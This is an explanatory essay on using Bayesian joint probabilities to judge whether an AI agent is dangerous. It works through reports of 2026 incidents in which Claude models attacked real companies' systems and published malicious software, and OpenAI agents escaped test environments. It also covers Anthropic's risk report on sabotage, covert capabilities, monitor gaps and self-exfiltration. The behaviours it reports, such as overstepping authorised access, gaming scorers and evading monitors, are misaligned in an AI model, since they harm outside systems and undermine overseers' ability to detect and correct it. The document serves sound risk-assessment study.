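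The cause differed between cases. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was dealing with a real company. When researchers paused the transcript at different points and asked, it said the company was real 89% of the time, but it also said it had authorisation 75% of the time. In re-runs from the middle of the transcript, the rate of action against the company stayed at about two-thirds when researchers added a record showing that it was years old. A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read pages or data. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore tended to assume it had permission, but clear instructions could control this tendency.

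An internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic re-ran the transcript from that moment for up to ten actions at a time, and the model stopped in 5.5% of the re-runs. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would have a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. If its decisions to stop were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

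### Did Mythos 5 act only because it thought the internet was simulated?

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security firms that were checking new software. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. The incident is weak evidence of a propensity to knowingly harm real systems if that belief fully explains the model's actions, but much stronger evidence if it would have gone ahead anyway.

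Anthropic took the transcript up to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, changed the evidence in it, and let the model continue many times. With the evidence unchanged, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of continuations. With added signs of a real system, it did so in 88%. In both cases, it went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time.

A rough calculation shows that the simulation explanation fits poorly. Suppose the model acted only when it did not mention that the target might be real. Without changes, 89% of continuations lacked any such mention, so the model must have acted in about half of them to reach 45% overall. With the added signs, only 12% lacked it, so at the same rate the model should have acted in about 6% of all continuations.

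A weaker form of the explanation could still hold, because a model that writes that a target might be real may still think it probably isn't. In another version of the test, the researchers added a line stating that the target was live on the public internet. The model then never published the software by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated alternative. So its beliefs did affect its behavior, but only when there was no room for doubt. An agent that stops only when it is certain of doing real harm has a dangerous propensity, because real systems are rarely labeled as real.

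Other findings support this reading. When separate copies of Mythos 5 assessed the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to be real, whereas the model in the incident clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its actions. The re-runs may exaggerate the tendency, though, because they began after the model had already taken steps in that direction. When Anthropic added a reminder to stay within the task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, and 40% of the time if three steps of its own work followed.

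Anthropic also built simulated versions of the exercise from scratch. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the models had correctly written that the situation was fake in some way. A simulation therefore can't show whether a model harms only fake targets or is also careless about real ones. The rates are also probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour.

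Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has told Claude to attack anything. But in simulated coding tasks unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its environment in 59% of runs. The models could not complete those tasks any other way, so the result shows how Mythos 5 behaves when stuck, but not how often it gets stuck.

### What a clean record is worth

Companies also cite the absence of past harm as evidence of safety. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that if the agent in the running example were dangerous, there was an 80% chance the harm would have appeared during the past year. A dangerous agent would then have a clean record 20% of the time, and a harmless one always would. After a clean year, the weight of the dangerous combination falls from 0.02 to 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, while the total weight of the other seven stays at 0.98. The probability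 of danger is now 0.004/0.984, or 0.41%.

| | Before | After the clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 50% | 49.2% |
| Propensity | 10% | 8.5% |
| Opportunity | 40% | 39.0% |
| Danger | 2.0% | 0.41% |

The clean record lowers the probability of danger by about 80% but changes the probability of each condition only slightly, because it is evidence against the combination and doesn't show which condition is missing. Multiplying the three updated probabilities would give 1.6%, four times the correct probability of danger.

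This matters when the company changes something. Suppose it replaces the agent with a successor that is certain to be capable, while propensity and opportunity stay the same. The successor would be dangerous in two of the old combinations: the one that was already dangerous, with a weight of 0.004, and the one that lacked only capability, with a weight of 0.02. Its probability of danger is 0.024/0.984, or 2.4%, compared with 4.0% without the record. The record therefore lowers the probability of danger by about four-fifths for the old agent but only two-fifths for the new one.

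How much the record reveals about propensity depends on what the company knows about the other conditions during that year.

| What the company knows about the year | Propensity after the clean record |
|---|---|
| Only the priors | 8.5% |
| The route was open | 6.3% |
| The route was open and the agent was capable | 2.2% |
| The route was closed | 10% |

In the last row, an agent with the tendency would have left the same record as one without it, so the record is no evidence about capability or propensity. A company that kept an agent away from its weights for a year, and then gave it access because nothing had gone wrong, would have learned nothing relevant from the wait.

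### Whether anyone would have noticed

The 0.8 is the chance that a dangerous agent does the harm during the period and someone notices. If the agent would do it 80% of the time but people would notice only half of those cases, the 0.8 becomes 0.4, and the probability of danger after a clean record is 1.2% instead of 0.41%. If the agent waits for a better moment, the 0.4 falls further.

The 2026 incidents suggest that problems can go unnoticed for a long time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. According to OpenAI's account, which METR did not check, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Someone looking at OpenAI's record in June might still have called it clean.

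Anthropic did not find one of its four incidents until August, though it dated from January. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The wider search makes the absence of other such incidents much better evidence because it was more likely to find any that had occurred. Finding the four known incidents is also some reason to trust the search.

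However, automatic review can fail when a model's reasoning misleads the monitor. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated, so the bias that made the harm more likely also made it harder to notice.

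Engineers often use a period without failures to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If a machine runs 3,000 independent sessions without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about once in 1,000 sessions. But that limit applies to later sessions only if the agent, tasks and permissions stay much the same. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing a modern AI system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

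### METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR (2026) used a clean record as evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had argued that the risk of the model's misaligned actions substantially enabling a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR agreed, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability.

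The full text of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows why METR needed this extra evidence. METR's two main objections were that the evidence against dangerous goals was weak, partly because the model might have recognised the tests, and that little evidence set an upper limit on what the model could do on its own. A clean record is useful here because it is evidence about danger as a whole, even when the tests of each condition are poor.

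The record METR cited has two parts, and they support different conclusions. The lack of dramatic demonstrations is evidence about capability, because many users push a new model as far as they can and publicise the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if the model had the dangerous capability, there would be a 70% chance of someone demonstrating it publicly within weeks. The lack of a demonstration would lower the probability of capability in the running example from 50% to 23%, and the probability of danger from 2% to 0.9%. It would lower them less if the harm needed a skill that users seldom try to show off, such as hiding sabotage in ordinary work.

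The lack of major incidents is weaker evidence. Anthropic defined sabotage as autonomous action that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, so the catastrophe might come long after the sabotage. Its eight pathways include quietly doing poor work on safety research and corrupting the training data of future models, and a capable saboteur would try to hide both. Several pathways also require access to Anthropic's own systems, which members of the public can't give the model. For those pathways, weeks of public use without an incident are not evidence of safety, and only the record of the model's use inside Anthropic is relevant.

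METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, a programming tool, from 10% of use to nearly all of it, which gives some idea of how good that internal record was. Suppose monitoring were the only way to notice the harm in the running example, and the agent would do it once. With 10% coverage, the 0.8 would become 0.08, and a clean record would lower the probability of danger only from 2% to 1.8%. With full coverage, a clean record would lower it to 0.41%. Low coverage matters less for a harm that recurs, since monitoring a random tenth of sessions gives an 88% chance of seeing at least one of 20 sessions in which the harm occurs.

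A record free of major incidents can still contain minor ones. METR counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tests, compared with five for the previous version, though it used different methods for the two. It also knew that the model had shown some deceptive behaviour in a simulated business and a tendency to acquire access keys. None of this was sabotage, but METR took it as a sign that other misbehaviour might have escaped detection. It recommended that Anthropic study what opportunities for sabotage its models have inside the company, and track how often the milder behaviours occur. Because minor incidents are more frequent than serious ones, they can reveal a change in propensity much earlier.

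A record from one company also does not automatically apply to another. Anthropic had listed the assumptions under which its conclusion would extend to similar future models. METR wanted Anthropic to add the assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude on a large scale, because a developer with weaker safeguards might give the model more opportunities for sabotage.

The January incident that Anthropic found in August involved an early version of Opus 4.6. METR's statement about the released model's public use was still accurate, and Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than the other three, partly because the model repeatedly tried to abandon its task. The incident does not refute METR's conclusion, since METR was assessing sabotage, which is different from breaking into outside systems during a misconfigured exercise. But the incident was already in Anthropic's transcripts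 when METR wrote its review, and nobody had noticed it, which is a reason to put the chance of noticing sabotage within a few weeks well below 0.8.

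## Building the joint posterior

The evaluator has a capability score, a clean result from a staged scene, and a list of what the agent's account can reach. The company wants a single probability that the agent will copy its weights to an outside server. To get it, she can put the eight combinations of the three conditions in a table and apply Bayes' rule to all of them at once.

1. Fix one harm, one deployment and one period. Here the harm is that the agent copies its weights out at least once in the 1,000 tasks the company has planned.
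2. Give each cell a prior probability, so that the eight add up to 1.
3. For each test, write down how probable the observed result is in every cell.
4. In each cell, multiply the prior by those probabilities.
5. Add up the eight products and divide each one by the total. The answers are the joint posterior.
6. Read off the probability of danger from the cell in which all three conditions hold.
7. Change the inputs that are most in doubt and repeat the calculation.

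Most mistakes happen at step 3. An evaluator who writes down one figure for "capable agents" has already averaged over those that would copy their weights and those that wouldn't. If the two groups score differently, the average hides the most important difference.

She doesn't need exact probabilities at that step. It is enough to know, for example, that a low score is five times as likely from one kind of agent as from another, because doubling every entry for a test result also doubles the total and leaves the posterior unchanged. She needs to be more careful in step 2, because a cell with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the tests show. She should use zero only for a combination that is impossible.

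### The calculation

Suppose the company plans to let the agent maintain the storage system, so the evaluator raises the probability of opportunity from 0.4 to 0.9. Capability stays at 0.5 and propensity at 0.1, and she treats the three as independent before the tests. The agent scores low on the capability test and then leaves the weights alone in the staged scene. The table uses the same invented test figures as before, including the 50% chance that a capable, harm-prone agent scores low and the 82% chance that it gets a clean result.

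| Capability | Propensity | Opportunity | Prior | Chance of a low score | Chance of a clean result | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.045 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.01845 | 3.7% |
| yes | yes | no | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.00205 | 0.4% |
| yes | no | yes | 0.405 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.03969 | 7.9% |
| yes | no | no | 0.045 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.00441 | 0.9% |
| no | yes | yes | 0.045 | 0.95 | 0.365 | 0.01560 | 3.1% |
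| no | yes | no | 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.365 | 0.00173 | 0.3% |
| no | no | yes | 0.405 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.37706 | 75.3% |
| no | no | no | 0.045 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.04190 | 8.4% |

The products sum to 0.50089, so an agent drawn from these priors would produce this pair of results about half the time. Dividing the first product by that total gives a 3.7% probability of danger.

If the agent had scored high instead, the first product would be the same, because a capable, harm-prone agent is equally likely to score high or low. The total would be 0.44036 and the probability of danger 4.2%. The probability of danger started at 4.5%, so neither score changes it much, though the probability of capability is 12.9% after a low score and 94.8% after a high one.

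In the low-score case, multiplying the separate posteriors gives about a quarter of the correct figure. The rows with capability add up to 12.9%, those with propensity to 7.6%, and those with opportunity to 90%, so the product is 0.9%. This is too low because the 7.6% is an average over all agents with these results, most of which are incapable and harmless. Among the capable ones, 32% have the propensity.

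The priors need not be independent. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 16% of capable agents and 4% of incapable ones tend to copy their weights, which keeps the overall figure at 10%. The evaluator changes only the prior column, and the probability of danger after the same two results is 5.6%.

### Varying the doubtful inputs

Each row of the next table changes one input and holds the others fixed. The score is low and the result is clean in every row. All the values are invented.

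| Input (value used above) | Lower value | Danger | Higher value | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of capability (0.5) | 0.2 | 1.0% | 0.9 | 16.3% |
| Prior probability of propensity (0.1) | 0.01 | 0.4% | 0.3 | 11.7% |
| Probability of opportunity (0.9) | 0.4 | 1.6% | 1 | 4.1% |
| Chance that a capable, harm-prone agent scores low (0.5) | 0.1 | 0.8% | 0.95 | 6.7% |
| Chance that it gives a clean result (0.82) | 0.365 | 1.7% | 0.95 | 4.2% |

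The prior for propensity is the most awkward of these. The final probability is almost proportional to it, and the clean result was meant to narrow the range for propensity but barely did. Two evaluators who agree about every test could report 0.4% and 11.7% because they started with different priors. An honest report to the company would give both figures and the priors behind them.

The evaluator can reduce the chance that a capable, harm-prone agent scores low, for instance by training the agent on correct demonstrations before testing it. If that chance falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the probability of danger after a low score is 0.8% instead of 3.7%, and after a high score it is 7.3% instead of 4.2%. If the company refuses to release any agent with more than a 5% chance of danger, it would release this agent whatever its score on the original test, but only after a low score on the improved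 one.

### When one fact affects both tests

Multiplying the two chances within a row assumes that the tests are conditionally independent given the cell. The evaluator can check this row by row. In the row for agents that are capable, harm-prone and have an open route, for example, the assumption fails if an agent's low score would still help her predict how it would behave in the staged scene.

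Here it probably would, since an agent that recognises one test is likely to recognise the other. Suppose capable agents recognise either both tests or neither, and do so 80% of the time. A capable, harm-prone agent that recognises them scores low 60% of the time and gives a clean result 95% of the time. One that doesn't recognise them scores low 10% of the time and gives a clean result 30% of the time. These invented numbers produce the same separate chances as before, 0.5 for a low score and 0.82 for a clean result. But the chance of getting both is now

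0.8 × 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.462

and not 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. The probability of danger after a low score and a clean result rises from 3.7% to 4.1%. After a high score and a clean result it falls from 4.2% to 3.7%. The order has reversed, so the company should now be slightly more worried by the agent that did badly on the capability test. The change is small in percentage points, but an evaluator who assumed independence would have told the company that the low score was the better news.

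Adding recognition as a fourth yes-or-no variable fixes this and doubles the number of cells to sixteen. The two results are then independent within each cell. With more tests and more shared causes, the table soon becomes too long to fill in by hand.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents a large joint probability table without listing every cell. Each variable is a node, with an arrow to it from every variable it directly depends on. The analyst specifies each node's probabilities given the nodes that point to it. The probability of any complete combination of values is the product of the matching entries, one from each node.

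In the running example, capability, propensity and opportunity have no arrows into them. Capability has an arrow to recognition because more capable agents recognise tests more often. The capability score depends on capability, propensity and recognition, and the staged scene depends on propensity and recognition. A full table for these six yes-or-no variables would need 63 separate numbers, but the network needs at most 17. The evaluator can also add a danger node whose table has a 1 where all three conditions hold and a 0 in the other seven rows, so a high value for one condition can never make up for the absence of another.

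The aircraft-threat system of Benavoli and colleagues has much the same layout. Its last step adds the intent and capability scores. Replacing that step with a danger node would adapt the system to a harm that occurs only when every condition is met.

A Bayesian network also shows when we can legitimately infer intent from capability and opportunity, as TANDI does for attackers on computer networks. If the three conditions are connected only through their joint effects, learning that an agent is skilled and has access should not change our estimate of its propensity. Observing one of those effects, or its absence, makes the conditions dependent. This is why a year without harm counted more strongly against the agent's propensity when the company knew that the route had been open and the agent capable. TANDI starts from an observed effect, an attack in progress, but an evaluator assessing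 a new agent has no such observation.

A network for misuse needs separate nodes for the person's attempt, the model's compliance and the model's skill. Benchmark scores can be added as evidence nodes, with an arrow from skill to score because the skill produces the score. Suppose criminals want a model's help to break into company networks, and the model's skill is low, medium or high with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With the model's help, break-in attempts succeed 2%, 10% or 30% of the time at those levels, or 10% on average. Suppose also that models at the three levels score above 60% on a hacking benchmark with probabilities of 0.05, 0.4 and 0.9.

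If the model scores above 60%, the probability that its skill is high rises from 20% to 55%, and the average success rate rises to 20%. If criminals get past the model's refusals 40% of the time, an attempt to use it now leads to a break-in 8.2% of the time, compared with 4% before the score. If better refusals let only 10% of attempts through, that falls to 2.0%, and the analyst would change only the compliance node. The same result on a second benchmark with the same figures raises the average success rate to 25%, if the two scores are independent at each level of skill. If the benchmarks share questions, they need another common node for whether the model saw those questions in training.

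### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Developers rarely publish calculations of this kind. The most detailed public attempt to combine evidence about propensity, capability and safeguards is probably the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

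The forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* groups the eight pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic assesses into four pairs. A model could spoil safety research, either by putting in less than full effort across the board or by undermining particular projects. It could help future misaligned models by hiding backdoors in code or by poisoning their training data. It could escape control by copying itself outside Anthropic, which is the harm in the running example, or by running undetected inside it. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

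Anthropic wants to estimate the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that safeguards fail to prevent. A computation counts as misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable, or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains its models on. It doesn't have to be observable. Honest mistakes don't count, so the definition is narrower than propensity as defined here, which includes a tendency to have accidents.

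Anthropic then divides misalignment on the eight pathways into kinds. Some is already known. The unknown kind may be pervasive, meaning that it appears across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, meaning that it appears so narrowly that testing could miss it. For each kind, Anthropic factors the risk as

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

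The forum post collects the ratings that Anthropic gives these factors, and the claims that support them.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | high, since Anthropic has observed it | low (Claim 2) | low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | very low (Claim 3) | no rating | somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | low, for probability and harm together (Claim 4) | | low (Claim 5) |

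The three rows rely on different conditions for reassurance. With known misalignment, the tendency is already present, so reassurance has to come from safeguards and from the limited harm the tendency leads to. For unknown pervasive misalignment, reassurance comes almost entirely from the claim that the tendency is absent. Treating these cases separately uses the evidence better than a single propensity rating does, because a good monitor is more useful against a fault the company has seen than against one it hasn't.

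The formula follows the chain rule, so each factor is conditional on the ones before it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls it an accounting identity that is certainly true but useful only if somebody can measure the factors. The last factor is easy to measure wrongly, because it has to be the share of harm that gets past the safeguards, not the share of incidents. If safeguards stop nine incidents that would each have done one unit of damage and miss a tenth incident that does eleven units, they have missed 10% of the incidents but 55% of the harm. A model skilled enough to evade monitoring is probably also skilled enough to do more damage, so the share of harm missed is likely to be larger than the share of incidents missed.

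### Why covert capabilities link the factors

Anthropic's Claim 1 is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate and restrain them. A model with such capabilities could plan without writing its plans down, or disguise a harmful action as ordinary work. The evidence is that models did poorly on tests of reasoning without visible text, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising actions and acting selectively.

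Claim 1 supports the ratings of all three factors, though it isn't itself a rating of any of them. Anthropic has seen no severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models, but this is good evidence of its absence only if those models couldn't hide it. Its alignment assessments are reassuring only if a misaligned model would have trouble passing them. Its monitors reduce the unmitigated fraction only if they can detect what the model is doing. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

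To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model has a 10% chance of having strong covert capabilities and, independently, a 10% chance of being misaligned. An aligned model always passes the alignment assessment. A misaligned model passes 10% of the time without covert capabilities and 80% of the time with them. Safeguards miss 10% of the harm from a misaligned model without covert capabilities and 80% from one with them.

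When the model passes the assessment, the probability that it is misaligned falls to 1.9%, and the probability that it has covert capabilities rises slightly, to 10.7%, because those capabilities make passing easier. Safeguards then miss 17.5% of harm on average. Working out each combination separately gives the correct figure of 0.8%, whereas multiplying 1.9% by 17.5% gives only 0.3%. Nearly nine-tenths of the 0.8% comes from models that are both misaligned and covertly capable, although the probability of that combination is less than 1% after the assessment.

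If the evaluator could rule out covert capabilities, the 0.8% would fall to 0.1%. If she thought them 20% likely instead of 10%, it would rise to 1.5%. In this example, evidence about covert capabilities is worth more than another alignment assessment of the same kind, so Anthropic was right to put the claim first. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic had begun with evidence about propensity, first its prior expectations, drawn largely from experience with earlier models, and then its alignment assessment.

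The same link weakens arguments that seem to support one another. Anthropic bases Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained models to be misaligned, a review of the training process, and the alignment assessment. The forum post finds the second weak but the four persuasive together. Their combined strength depends on what they share. Suppose each line would look clean 30% of the time for a misaligned model without covert capabilities, and 90% of the time for one with them. If each line had a separate 10% chance of being undermined by covert capabilities, four clean results would have a likelihood ratio of 0.36⁴, or 0.017. If there were instead a single 10% chance that covert capabilities undermined all four, the ratio would be 0.9 × 0.3⁴ + 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.073, making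 the evidence about four times weaker.

Claim 5 is that safeguards will probably prevent most of the harm from known and context-dependent misalignment. In partial support, Anthropic argues that a model that misbehaved would probably do so many times, that many of those attempts would happen where monitors could see them, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then act. If monitors catch each attempt independently with probability 30%, the chance that ten attempts all escape detection is 2.8%. If there is a 10% chance that the model can lower that 30% to 1%, the chance that all ten escape rises to 11.6%.

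How far to trust figures like that 30% depends partly on how the monitoring works. According to thezvi's account, one automated monitor reads the output of most internal users, but only a 5% sample for some kinds of tool use. Another reads a quarter of the exchanges in which a common coding agent might take an impactful action. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true ones. Researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. The monitors skip any step in which the model uses no tools. Anthropic concedes that a model that understood its situation well enough could predict some of the gaps, though its models didn't name these weaknesses when it asked them to guess.

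### Objections to the report

Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 comes mostly from tests, and a model with covert capabilities might hide them in a test. Balesni and colleagues found the same circularity in arguments that a model is too limited to sandbag. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The evidence still has some value because earlier, weaker models give some idea of the trend, but more tests of the same kind can't lower the probability of covert capabilities much below its prior.

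thezvi makes a related point about evaluation awareness. Anthropic claims that models' recognition of tests only partly undermines its alignment assessments. He thinks that it undermines them much more in the case where the model is dangerously misaligned. In terms of the eight cells, a small effect averaged over all models is compatible with a large one in the cell that matters, and Anthropic needs the figure for that cell. In the running example, recognition changes the chance of a clean result a great deal for a harm-prone agent and hardly at all for a harmless one.

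He also rejects Claim 6, that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. Such misalignment would already have got past the assessments, so Anthropic would be badly wrong about its own model, and its safeguards rely on its understanding of that model. Anthropic partly allows for this by calling mitigation "likely" for known and context-dependent misalignment but only "somewhat likely" for the pervasive kind. The lower rating is appropriate because it assumes that pervasive misalignment exists. He and Anthropic disagree about how much further the rating should fall, and neither has a measurement to settle it.

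The distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is also open to question. A model that misbehaved only when it was confident that nobody was testing it, or when it had a lot to gain, would count as context-dependent, but it would be at least as dangerous as one that misbehaved everywhere. Anthropic says it is less confident about Claim 4, which covers context-dependent misalignment, than about Claim 3.

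Both commentators find the treatment of other routes to harm thin. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, and one commentator, in a forum post, reads the supporting argument as little more than an assurance that Anthropic tried hard to think of pathways. thezvi objects on statistical grounds that Anthropic drew up the eight pathways and then explained how it had dealt with each, so success on those eight is weak evidence about a ninth. He would give the list more weight if the people who designed the safeguards had not known what was on it. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents illustrates the worry. It was serious, most of the damage was incidental to the agents' aim of fooling a scorer, and it is hard to place on any of the eight pathways.

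### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "very low" in February. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the same rating but puts the risk higher than for earlier models. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents for the change, though hacking as such is not among the risks the August report covers.

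Anthropic explains that its claims would imply a very low risk on the eight pathways, but that it chose "low" because it had become less certain. That is a reasonable response to the incidents, which were evidence that its models take reckless actions and that its searches can miss such actions. The incidents therefore bear on both the probability of misalignment and the unmitigated fraction. But Anthropic adjusted the overall rating and left the individual claims much as they were, so a reader can't tell which claims the incidents weakened, or by how much. When it published the report, Anthropic also had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a separate incident that occurred while AISI was testing Mythos 5.

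The total risk is the sum of the risk on the eight pathways, the risk outside them and the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment. Claim 8 rates the last of these "low", so, as thezvi points out, the total could not have been "very low" whatever the other claims showed. He is inclined to call it "medium". Anthropic also later revised its February rating to "low", so part of the increase is a correction to its earlier estimate.

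Nobody can settle the argument between "low" and "medium", because Anthropic doesn't define the words numerically. The factors have the same problem. If "low" means anything from 1% to 10%, the product of two "low" factors lies between 0.01% and 1%, and no rule determines which word describes the result. With numbers, readers could change one input, see what happens to the rest, and check whether the ratings are consistent with one another, though the judgements would be no more accurate.

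Even so, Anthropic has set out its reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to find these faults. thezvi disputes several of the claims but calls the report a moderately positive update overall, because Anthropic disclosed a good deal that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. The report names the claim that the others depend on and lists ways that claim could be wrong. It also includes a critique by Claude, which raises a concern that training may have shaped the models to do well on the alignment assessment. Anthropic has set out its reasoning this way since its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which stated for each pathway how much of the reassurance came from capability, propensity, detection or facts specific to that pathway.

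On 20 October, METR staff published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside review they describe as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's check. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, summarises the outcome as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. Because the reviewers worked from Anthropic's own account of the evidence, their agreement is a check on its reasoning but adds little to the evidence. They had no separate way to find out whether Anthropic is wrong about its models' covert capabilities.

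## Judging each condition or judging the whole

A company that has a probability for each condition still has to decide whether to apply its threshold for concern to each condition separately or to the probability of danger as a whole. Courts face the same choice in any case with several elements.

To win a civil suit for negligence, a plaintiff has to prove a breach of duty, causation and damages, and the usual standard is a probability above 0.5. Suppose the jury gives each element a probability of 0.6. All three meet the standard, but if they are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. In a criminal trial with a standard of 0.9, three independent elements, each with a probability of 0.9, would leave a 27% chance that at least one was false.

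Lawyers call this the conjunction problem. *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017) traces it to two rules that people attribute to the law. Under the first, a plaintiff wins if she proves each element to the standard of proof, while under the second she wins only if she proves the whole claim to that standard. Probability theory requires neither rule, but it shows that they can give opposite verdicts.

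### How lawyers have answered it

Schwartz and Sober's solution, which they credit to the law professor Dale Nance, is to treat proof of each element as necessary but not sufficient. A claim cannot be more probable than any of its elements, so a jury that finds one element below the standard can stop there and find for the defendant. If every element passes, the jury still has to consider the claim as a whole. Schwartz and Sober surveyed model jury instructions from 55 American jurisdictions. Fewer than a quarter in civil cases, and a third in criminal cases, told jurors to find for the claimant or the prosecution once each element met the standard. However, jurors who fill in a form with a separate question for each element may take a "yes" to every question as settling the case.

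This solution is logically sound but looks hard on plaintiffs. If a claim has four independent elements, each needs a probability of about 84% for the whole claim to reach 50%. Schwartz and Sober reply that the elements of a claim are seldom independent. Careless acts tend to injure people, so proof of one element usually supports the others. If fault has a probability of 95% given causation, causation needs a probability of only a little over 52.63% for the claim to exceed 50%.

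Dependence between the elements can narrow the gap without closing it, as they acknowledge. If the first element has a probability of 0.6 and the other two each have a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, the probability of all three is only 0.486 and the plaintiff loses. Dependence can also widen the gap when one element makes another less likely. That is unusual in a coherent story about an accident, but it can easily happen with an AI agent, because a company may withdraw access from an agent that visibly misbehaves.

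Charles Nesson, another legal scholar, defends judging each element rather than the whole claim. He argues that once jurors find an element probable, they should treat it as established and suppress any remaining doubt. In his example, one element has a probability of 70% and another 60%. Both hold with probability 42%, only the first with 28%, only the second with 18%, and neither with 12%, so the outcome the plaintiff needs is the most probable of the four. But the defendant needs only one element to fail, and the other three outcomes total 58%. In the running example, the probability of danger is 61% after one positive result on each condition, and Nesson's method would treat the danger as certain.

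Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that jurors compare explanations. On their theory, a plaintiff whose explanation has a probability of 0.4 can win if the defendant's two explanations have 0.1 each. Schwartz and Sober object that the remaining 0.4 belongs to explanations nobody presented, and if most of those favour the defendant, the jury will often be wrong. A defendant can also win without offering an explanation. A drug company, for example, may argue only that nobody knows what caused the plaintiff's stroke. If jurors may count every explanation that nobody presented, the theory leads to the same verdicts as the ordinary 0.5 standard.

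Comparing explanations works badly for danger because seven of the eight combinations of the three conditions are harmless. If each condition has a probability of 0.6 and they are independent, the dangerous combination is the most probable, at 21.6%, but the agent is still 78.4% likely to be harmless. A company also has reason to worry about danger long before it becomes the best explanation. If the harm is serious enough, a 2% chance of danger may be too high, even though the agent is 49 times as likely to be harmless.

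Kevin Clermont instead changes the logic, arguing in *Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic* (2017) that a court's findings are partial truths rather than probabilities that something will turn out to be absolutely true. A conjunction of partial truths is as true as its least true part, so three elements at 0.6 give a claim at 0.6. This rule suits matters of degree, such as how strict a company's monitoring is, better than yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agent's weights reached an outside server. Schwartz and Sober examine his example of a man who is 60% likely to have committed an act that is 70% a case of fault. Clermont puts the man's fault at 60%, which amounts to rounding the 70% up to 100%.

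Clermont's number can, however, be read as an ordinary probability. If each element has a probability of 0.6, the Fréchet bounds put the probability of the whole claim at 0.6 at most. A court that used this figure would be assuming that the elements are either all true or all false, which favors the plaintiff. The same assumption is cautious for someone assessing whether an AI system is safe.

### When the aim is to show safety

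A company that wants to release an agent is in the defendant's position, because the agent is harmless if any one condition fails. The probability of danger cannot exceed that of the least probable condition, whether or not the conditions are independent, so the company only needs to show that one condition is improbable enough.

In one respect, the company has a heavier burden than a civil defendant, who wins if the jury puts the probability of any element at 0.5 or below. The company has to bring the probability of one condition down to that condition's much lower limit.

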